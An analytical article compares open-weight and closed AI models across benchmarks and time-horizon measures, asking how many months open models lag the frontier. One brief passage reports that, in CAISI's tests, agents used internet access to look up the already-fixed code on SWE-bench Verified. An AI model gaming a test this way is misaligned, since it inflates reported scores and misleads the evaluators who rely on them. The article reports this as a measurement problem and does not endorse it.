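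In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history into three periods and give each its own tests. They think it would be a mistake to draw one continuous trend, because benchmarks stop being informative once developers have trained their models to do well on them. They express every result as a percentage of the period's best and average the percentages.

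In their account, the gap moves in cycles. A closed lab discovers something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. They measure how long an open model takes to match the first closed model of each period, and conclude that this time halves with every cycle.

| Period | Tests | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | School mathematics, short programs, trivia, multiple-choice questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
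| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Competition mathematics, expert-level questions and others | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Software engineering, work in a terminal, web research, banking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| | | or GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months start in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. Starting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would make it 20 months.

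The starting gaps shrank as well. Llama 2, the first open model that Cloutier and colleagues compare, scored 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo (39.9 to 75.7). DeepSeek-R1 began the reasoning period only 12.1 points behind. Because it was still behind, Cloutier and colleagues count 8.5 months until the updated R1 did as well as o1-preview. Raschka puts the original R1 130 days behind, counting from when a closed model first did at least as well as R1.

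The evidence for halving is thin. Three closing times give only two ratios, and the authors chose the periods and models after they knew how events had turned out. Changing some of those choices changes the result:

- Half of 8.5 months is a little over four. Claude Opus 4.5 comes close to that at 4.8 months, but GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the authors' own tests. It took six months to match, a fall of less than a third. They prefer Opus 4.5 as the starting point because experts found it more reliable in use.
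- GPT-3.5 Turbo was no longer the best closed model when Meta released Llama 2, because GPT-4 had been out for four months. Starting from GPT-4 gives 14 to 16 months on Epoch AI's figures. This makes little difference to the trend.
- Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 update at 136 and o1-preview at 135. If that is right, open models closed the second gap in 6.3 months at most, and the third took almost as long. The margin is small enough to be noise, but so are some of the margins in the SemiAnalysis comparison.

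It seems well supported that open models now match a given closed model sooner than they did in 2023, since this holds under all of these choices. But they aren't necessarily getting closer to the frontier, because closed developers have also sped up. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the leading closed laboratories released a model every 213 days on average in the first period, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Measured in releases, open developers are no closer than they were in the first period. Dividing the closing times by these intervals puts them about 2.4 releases behind in the first period, 2.2 in the second, and 2.9 (for Opus 4.5) or 3.6 (for GPT-5.2) in the third.

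The paper also raises the objection that closed laboratories may look slower than they are because they spend longer on safety testing, but it replies that this delay isn't new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. The paper estimates an equivalent delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026. If these figures are right, the delay has become shorter and can't explain why open models catch up sooner. But it does mean that the gap between the models laboratories have built is larger than the lag between public releases.

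### Near parity in July 2026

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than any open model since Llama 3.1 405B, at least on some measures. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index at launch, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. It may have scored higher than Fable 5 on the composite used by Cloutier and colleagues. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

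*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimated K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, with few results available. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below the then seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The 95 days on Raschka's scale fall between the two estimates, but that figure counts from the publication of the weights 11 days later.

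It is hard to call this parity when the lag is almost half a year on one of the two scales. If K3 did catch up, it soon fell behind again. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, five weeks after K3's weights came out, and had released Fable 5.2 by the time Moonshot's next model had been out for a month.

### Is the lag heading towards zero?

Several people have extended the recent trend to the point where the gap disappears. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on one benchmark and projected that they would reach zero around December 3. The post was partly a joke and warned that a single benchmark might not be representative. On that date, Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

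The gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index has shrunk. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported in April that the best open models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. A year earlier, the open and closed scores had been 22 and 35, so the gap fell from 13 points to six. But open models were further behind on the hardest tests. On CritPt, which consists of research-level physics problems, the three best open models scored between 4% and 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. An average that includes easier tests can make the two groups look closer than they are on new and difficult work.

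Forecasts also depend on which index is used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extends the trends on the Intelligence Index and projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027. The same method projects no overtaking on Epoch AI's index, because the American trend there is steeper. Neither projection deserves much confidence, because a line fitted to a few years of data can't predict the next advance like reasoning models, and such advances have reopened the gap before.

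The full series fits a drop in open models' lag from more than a year to a few months, mostly by mid-2024, better than a continuing decline to zero. Since then, the lag has fluctuated without a clear trend, from close to zero at times to nearly ten months at one point on one index.

According to TIME, Epoch AI's researchers said in 2024 that the lag, which they put at about a year, gave policymakers and laboratories time to assess a new capability before it appeared in open models. Estimates for 2026 put the lag at two to six months, so an assessment that begins only when a closed model goes on sale has to be finished in that time.

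## Why do measurements of the gap disagree?

In April 2026, two sets of tests gave very different estimates of how far DeepSeek's new open-weight model, V4 Pro, lagged behind closed models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran its own tests and concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

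CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months" on reasoning tests and was slightly worse than the best closed models at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek's more cautious estimate narrows the disagreement but still leaves a difference of several months.

### How CAISI tested V4 Pro

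CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five domains, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 did well. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their tasks are not public, so developers cannot train on them. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language.

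| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| | PortBench (held-out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
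| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

SWE-bench Verified is a public test in which models repair real faults in open-source software. V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on it and 34 points behind on PortBench. At least part of this difference arises because all strong models now get similar scores on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6, a closed model, came within 2 points of GPT-5.5 on that test but trailed it by 18 on PortBench. DeepSeek may also have trained V4 on public tests or on tasks much like them, which could explain some of the difference.

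CAISI's evaluation of an earlier model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, suggests that the gap also depends on how many steps a task takes. K2 Thinking came within about 3 points of GPT-5 on two tests of expert knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and slightly beat it on one mathematics test (CAISI, 2025). It was further behind on public tests that take many steps, scoring 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and 56% on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 scored 63% and the older Opus 4 scored 67%. V4's largest deficit, 39 points, was also on a test of this kind, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 hard challenges on a university's hacking platform and does not count as held-out.

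### How scores become months

CAISI combines the nine results with a simpler version of the formula behind Epoch AI's index. Every task gets its own difficulty and the slope is the same for all of them, so the chance of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

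GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260 and V4 has 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference multiplies them by 3^2.3, or about 12. On a task V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 to 1, a 93% chance. NIST (2026) describes the scale for a later evaluation slightly differently, with 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. The factor is then 14, and GPT-5.5's chance is still 93%.

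The same factor has very different effects on easier and harder tasks. If V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. If V4 solves it 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.7%, a difference that could easily go undetected in a short mathematics contest.

The lag is the time since a closed model first had a rating like V4's. The closest match to V4's rating is that of GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek's results put Opus 4.6 level with V4, but CAISI rates Opus 4.6 at 999, which means its odds of solving any given task are three times V4's. CAISI gives margins of 28 points either way for V4 and GPT-5.5, so random error explains little of the disagreement with DeepSeek. These margins do not cover the effect of choosing other benchmarks or running them differently.

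### Private benchmarks show a longer lag

CAISI had only two held-out tests. A group that includes the people who run the private test WeirdML made a broader comparison, using eight private and nine public benchmarks. They found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

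The group set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, it found the first closed model and the first open model to pass and counted the months between them. R1, for example, passed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, and each counts as a separate measurement. Together, the benchmarks produced about 110 measurements.

One reader asked how Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, could appear ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when Grok 4, the oldest closed model the reader named as beating it, came out only six months earlier, in July 2025. The group replied that its method counts every gap an open model closes, including old ones. Suppose an open model passes three thresholds at once, which closed models had passed 10, 7 and 5 months earlier. The group's method would record the average, just over 7 months, while Raschka's would record 5. The group's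 method therefore gives longer lags than a comparison of whole models, but it does so on both public and private tests.

The other objection was that few open models had taken the private tests. By the same reader's account, the evaluator METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, and ARC-AGI-2 had no official result for V4. If an untested open model would have passed a threshold earlier, the true lag is shorter than the measured one. The group discarded measurements where this seemed likely. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgement, and the humans overruled it in some cases, always to keep a measurement. Missing results probably lengthen the measured lag more on private tests than on public ones.

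A single independent evaluator had run every model on only three of the nine public benchmarks, and many of the other scores came from developers. The difference between public and private tests seems real, but "almost twice as long" is only a rough estimate of its size.

DeepSeek's private test also shows a longer lag than its public tests. The company collected about 200 difficult programming tasks from its engineers and kept 30. V4 Pro passed 67% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47%, and Opus 4.5 passed 70%, or 73% with extended reasoning. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so V4 Pro was slightly worse than a five-month-old model, though the difference between 67% and 70% is only one task.

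### Training towards public tests

A developer can train a model on a benchmark's actual questions, often by accident because they are all over the internet, or on new tasks built to resemble them. Either practice raises the model's score more than its usefulness. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus "slightly more on benchmarks" than the American ones, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. He says open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, which are unlike the usual training tasks. But he also knows of many obscure tests on which open models are unexpectedly strong, and thinks it would be naive to attribute their standing to overfitting. He finds them less robust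 in use. For instance, they handle long contexts less well, so he has to restart them more often.

Models can also cheat during a test. The faults in SWE-bench Verified have all been repaired in later versions of the software, so the newer code contains the answers. CAISI found agents looking up this code when it gave them internet access to install other programs. Doing so inflates a model's score, so the effect on the lag depends on which models do it most.

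Private tests can bias the comparison the other way, making the lag look longer than it is. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could in principle use them to improve the model's score. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines without revealing the questions.

### The choice of benchmarks

Developers choose which results to announce, and they have an incentive to choose flattering ones. When an open developer does this, the lag looks shorter. Moonshot published 35 scores for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Opus 4.8 on 30. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that 24 of the 35 scores were for vision or agentic work, and none were for cybersecurity or the use of very long texts. These results support a claim that K3 codes about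 as well as the American models of the time, but not that it is better overall.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks probably lengthens the gap it measures. CAISI weights its five domains equally and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. If it applied those weights to the nine tests in the table, half the total weight falls on the three tests where V4 was furthest behind GPT-5.5: CTF-Archive-Diamond (20%), ARC-AGI-2 (20%) and PortBench (10%). The three mathematics tests share 20%.

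In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the large difference in ratings to these same three tests and criticize each. CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated its results on the rest statistically. Nobody outside CAISI can examine PortBench. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Nathan Lambert does.

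The criticism is partly valid, especially about the estimated score. But a test that every strong model nearly completes cannot reveal a difference between them, so difficult tests would dominate any fair comparison to some extent. It is harder to decide whether hacking and abstract puzzles should get two fifths of the weight. That weighting may suit a security agency, but it clearly does not suit a company choosing a model to summarise documents.

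### Token budgets and agent software

Scores on agentic tests depend partly on the software that lets the model run commands and on how much text the model may read and write before the evaluator stops it. CAISI allowed 500,000 "weighted tokens" on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, counting some tokens more heavily than others. DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps and a context of up to 512,000 tokens, which is probably more generous, though the units differ.

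On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%, respectively. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. But V4's score was about 7 points lower in CAISI's evaluation, and Opus's only about 2. Either CAISI's conditions suited V4 badly, or DeepSeek's suited it unusually well, or both.

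A tight budget lengthens the measured lag if open models need more tokens for the same work, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports of K3. The effect of simple agent software is harder to predict, but it makes the lag look shorter if closed models gain more from their developers' products. Brand objects that CAISI and Epoch AI give models little more than a command line and a loop, although developers train them to work inside fuller products such as Claude Code. He points out that such tests make porting software look infeasible, yet the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, ported it to another programming language in a million-line change. DeepSeek's own tests also used just a command line and a file editor, so the tools explain little of its disagreement with CAISI.

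### Unfamiliar models

Open models' lag looks longer when evaluators haven't found the prompts and settings that bring out the models' best work. This search, called elicitation, takes time, and evaluators have usually had more practice with American models. In a preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR spent about one working day on each, less than on some earlier models, and warned that other agent software might get much better results.

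Faulty hosting has the same effect. People who run private tests often protect their questions by avoiding the Chinese developers' own APIs and using other hosts, some of which run the models with subtle errors. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 itself on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a basic configuration error unlikely. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, and CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mostly about agentic work.

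Evaluators can also test closed models under conditions that customers don't get. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, which makes the lag longer than an ordinary customer would find.

### Closed models that are not on sale

All the lags so far count from a closed model's release, which makes the lag between laboratories look shorter than it is.

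The measured gap can change by months depending on when the count starts. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company launched the model on April 7 as part of its Glasswing project, without opening it to the general public, and put Fable 5 on public sale on June 9. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, against 160 for Fable 5. Compared with a count that starts at Fable 5's release, an open model that reaches this level will therefore appear two months further behind if the count starts with the April launch, and three and a half months further behind if it starts with internal use.

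The omission affects only some estimates. K3 scored well below both models, so including Mythos Preview leaves its backward-looking lag unchanged. The omission matters more for forecasts of when open models will reach the best existing closed model. Open developers also have unreleased models, but nobody outside the companies knows enough about either side's unreleased models to correct for them.

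The right starting date depends on the question. A buyer can ignore models that are not for sale, but a government that wants to know how long a dangerous ability takes to reach open-weight models should count from the first internal use.

### CAISI as an American government body

CAISI has an interest in the result, or at least its superiors do. Its tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. When the centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" (Quality Digest, 2025). Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according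 to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, called that evaluation industrial policy presented as science. Hartford complained that outsiders could not reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks and that it had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. The V4 evaluation drew a similar complaint on the forum Hacker News. The commenter ollin leaned towards the view that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for public tests, but also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the US government can run. An evaluator could produce this result without cheating, just by looking harder for faults when an American model does badly.

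Some of CAISI's other findings are hard to reconcile with a consistent bias. It scored K2 Thinking higher than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests. It found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated that open Chinese model, released in June, as level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of about six months.

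Evaluators outside the US government also find lags longer than two months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on hacking, and Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for 2026. Two months looks too short for V4 Pro, since DeepSeek's own private test suggests about five. Eight months is plausible for difficult and unfamiliar tasks, but that estimate depends heavily on three benchmarks. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would let others judge whether the test is fair. Publishing the tasks would let others check the scores, but developers could then train their models on those tasks.

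## Have open-weight models reached the level of the best coding models?

Open-weight models have reached the level of the best coding models on short programming tasks. On tasks that take a skilled person a few hours, the best open-weight model was about level with the best closed ones in October 2026, at least on ordinary software work. Any answer for work that takes a day or more is an inference, because METR, the main evaluator of such work, lists no open model released in 2026.

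For each of these levels, the table lists a closed model's score and an open model that came close to it or passed it. Fixing bugs in existing software has its own row because it takes more than writing short pieces of code.

| Level | Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing single functions | HumanEval | GPT-4o, 90.2%, May 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 90.2%, June 2024 |
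| Repairing real faults | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9%, November 2025 | MiniMax M2.5, 80.2%, February 2026 |
| Hours of agentic coding | SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4, 57.7%, March 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 58.6%, April 2026 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7%, October 2026 |
| A day of work or more | METR's time horizon | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, February 2026 | No estimate |

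Developers reported most of the percentages themselves, using settings they chose. The figures show roughly when open models reached each level, but differences of a point or two mean little.

### Single functions

HumanEval, published by OpenAI in 2021, is a set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the model is given the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a script runs the code against a set of tests. A score of 90% normally means that the model's first attempt passed every test on 90% of the problems.

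GPT-4 scored 67% on the HumanEval coding test in March 2023. Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta specialised for programming, reached about 54% that August. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Llama models took 13 months to match GPT-4 on this test but only two to match GPT-4o. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, another specialised model, matched GPT-4o in one month.

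Strong models now all do well on HumanEval, so it no longer separates them, but it does show how little hardware this level of skill now requires. RedMonk found that IBM's Granite 4.1, with 30 billion weights, does as well on the benchmark as Llama 3.1 405B did two years earlier. IBM is a RedMonk client, but the result is unsurprising given how fast small models have improved. At 4 bits per weight, Granite takes up about 15 GB, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

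### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the problem report, and must change the code to fix the problem. It succeeds if the change makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. Engineers who reviewed the problems judged that most would take less than an hour to fix. The main difficulty is finding the right place to make the change in a large, unfamiliar codebase.

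According to RedMonk, closed models made all the progress on this test from May 2025 until early 2026. In February 2026, open models from several Chinese companies joined the leading closed ones, with scores between 73% and 81%. RedMonk says MiniMax took one month to match Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.5 had scored just as high in November 2025, so the lag is closer to three months.

Anthropic then moved ahead again in April with Opus 4.7, which scored about 88%, while the best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored about 81%. Kimi K2.6 scored 80.2%, according to the vendor blog Kimchi. No open model had matched Opus 4.7 by mid-May, when RedMonk published its comparison.

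In CAISI's run of the test, V4 Pro trailed even the older Opus 4.6. So open models can repair most faults of this kind, but in early 2026 they were slightly worse at it than the best closed models. Judging by later results on harder tests, open models have probably passed 88% since then.

### Agentic coding over several hours

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, uses the same kind of scoring for larger code changes, many of which affect several files. Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of tasks, such as building a program or configuring a server. The model works from a command line on an isolated computer, and a script then checks whether the computer is in the right state.

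Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro in April 2026, compared with 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to the website Corsummit. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 a few days before K2.6 came out, so Opus 4.6 was no longer its newest model.

GLM-5.2 followed in June. According to AI Beat (2026), it scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and was reportedly the first open model above 80%. On FrontierSWE, a test of longer and more independent projects, it scored 74.4%, compared with 72.6% for GPT-5.5, which was then about two months old.

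GLM-5.2 was weaker outside coding. The Decoder found it about ten percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Opus 4.8 on one test of using software tools but fell well behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on another. Open models may be closer to the frontier in coding than in most other areas, which would fit developers' focus on coding as a skill that customers pay for and computers can score.

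### Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0

The best evidence for parity comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a version with tight limits on computing resources, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran the test separately and got 67% for K3.1 Pro, which Franzen describes as the leading result. The two scores are very close, so Moonshot probably didn't choose settings that inflated its own.

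The order of the three models is less certain. If the test had 100 tasks, a score of 66% would have a standard error of almost 5 points. K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 would then be indistinguishable, and K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra would only suggest that it is better. Franzen also points out that Moonshot combined its own results with scores reported by others, who used different agent software.

A more interesting question is what the score measures. The earlier Kimi K3 managed only 13% when Artificial Analysis tested it. K3.1 Pro has the same base model, which Moonshot trained further with reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Three months after K3's launch, its score on this test had risen by 54 points. Other coding scores rose much less:

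| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Artificial Analysis) | 13% | 67% |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon (Moonshot's internal test) | 56% | 61% |
| SciCode, scientific programming (Artificial Analysis) | 59% | 61% |

One possible reason is that Terminal-Bench 4.0 is strict. An agent that does nearly everything right but uses too much memory fails the task, so a moderately more careful agent could pass many tasks it would otherwise narrowly fail. Another is that Moonshot's training tasks resembled the test. Its training covered "hundreds of downstream domains", which surely included command-line work. Both may be true, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

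Results on a related test somewhat favour the second explanation. Terminal-Bench Science covers scientific computing, and at version 0.1 it is presumably too new for developers to have trained much towards it. K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% on it, compared with 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot figures that Franzen reproduces. The gap should be smaller if K3.1 Pro's command-line skill were fully general. But scientific computing also requires scientific knowledge, in which open models are weaker anyway.

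K3.1 Pro did better on SWE-Marathon, a test of extended coding. It scored 51.7, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 46.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 42.5, again by Moonshot's figures. The scores suggest that K3.1 Pro matched the leading closed models of October 2026 on ordinary software engineering tasks that take some hours, but was clearly behind in at least one specialised area. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which leads K3.1 Pro on Raschka's general scale, so these results don't show that K3.1 Pro matches the leading closed models of December.

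### How METR measures longer work

Percentages on different tests don't show how much work a model can take on. METR's time horizon does this more directly. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
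2. It runs each model six times on every task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has the same logistic shape as the ones behind Epoch AI's index, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

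METR first estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.92. At that slope, o3 should succeed 35% of the time on tasks that are twice as long as its 50% horizon, or about three hours.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The human times are for somebody new to the project, so a person who knew the code would need less. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work.

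### The open models METR has measured

METR published time horizons for six Chinese open-weight models in June 2025. The last two columns of the table use data from the same report to compare each model with the first closed model whose estimated horizon was at least as long.

| Open model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes (interval) | First closed model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
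| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 (1–5) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 (2–11) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 5 months |
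| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | o1, December 2024 | 6 months |

METR concluded that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. The lags for individual models are rough. For example, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had a horizon 15 seconds shorter than DeepSeek-V3's. Counting the two as equal would lengthen V3's lag from 3.5 months to six.

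Comparing time horizons in minutes can also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

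Almost all the horizons in the table lie in that flat region. The rise from Qwen2.5's 5 minutes to R1's 27 probably overstates how much open models improved. The gap that remained in May 2025, between 31 minutes for the updated R1 and 92 for o3, lies beyond the flat region, and the factor of three probably understates its significance.

METR added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November. Its list of updates runs to May 2026 but includes no later open-weight models, so Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are missing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, gives new estimates for closed models only. METR re-measured just 14 of the 33 models it had covered before, in part because some had been far from the frontier when they came out.

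METR also faces practical obstacles. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and for an open model, it must also find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of METR's private tasks. METR says it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and a model a few months behind the frontier is less urgent for that purpose.

### How long might the horizon of an open model be now?

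Closed models' time horizons have grown a great deal since METR last tested an open model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second number literally. Its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because almost all of METR's tasks had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

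The newest measurements are in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are again mostly estimates. Faisal's article doesn't mention any open models.

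These figures allow a crude estimate. If open models are three months behind and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best open model's horizon should be a little over half the frontier's, or about 22 hours if the frontier's is 40 hours. With a ten-month lag, the upper end of what the group behind WeirdML found on private benchmarks, it would be about 6 hours. Most of that range is above eight hours, so the best open models can probably complete some day-long tasks. But the estimate assumes that the lag is the same on long tasks as on other tests, and the CAISI results suggest that open models do worse as tasks get longer.

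In an internal Moonshot AI test that demonstrates such work, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking on top of an anatomical model with 402 muscle components. The simulated person at first collapsed within seconds, but after 167 separate assignments and 420 reviews it walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the training reward failed to improve the arm movements, the model stopped adjusting it and investigated how the simulator behaved. This persistence is impressive, and a skilled person would probably need more than a day to do the same. However, this is a single example selected by the developer, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

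### Reliability and repeated attempts

A 50% chance of success is too low for most paid work, and open models have trailed further when the required success rate is higher. In METR's 2025 data, o3's 50% horizon was three times as long as that of the updated R1. Its 80% horizon was more than five times as long, at 20 minutes compared with less than 4. The intervals are wide, so the difference between those ratios could be due to chance, but it fits Lambert's impression that open models are less robust.

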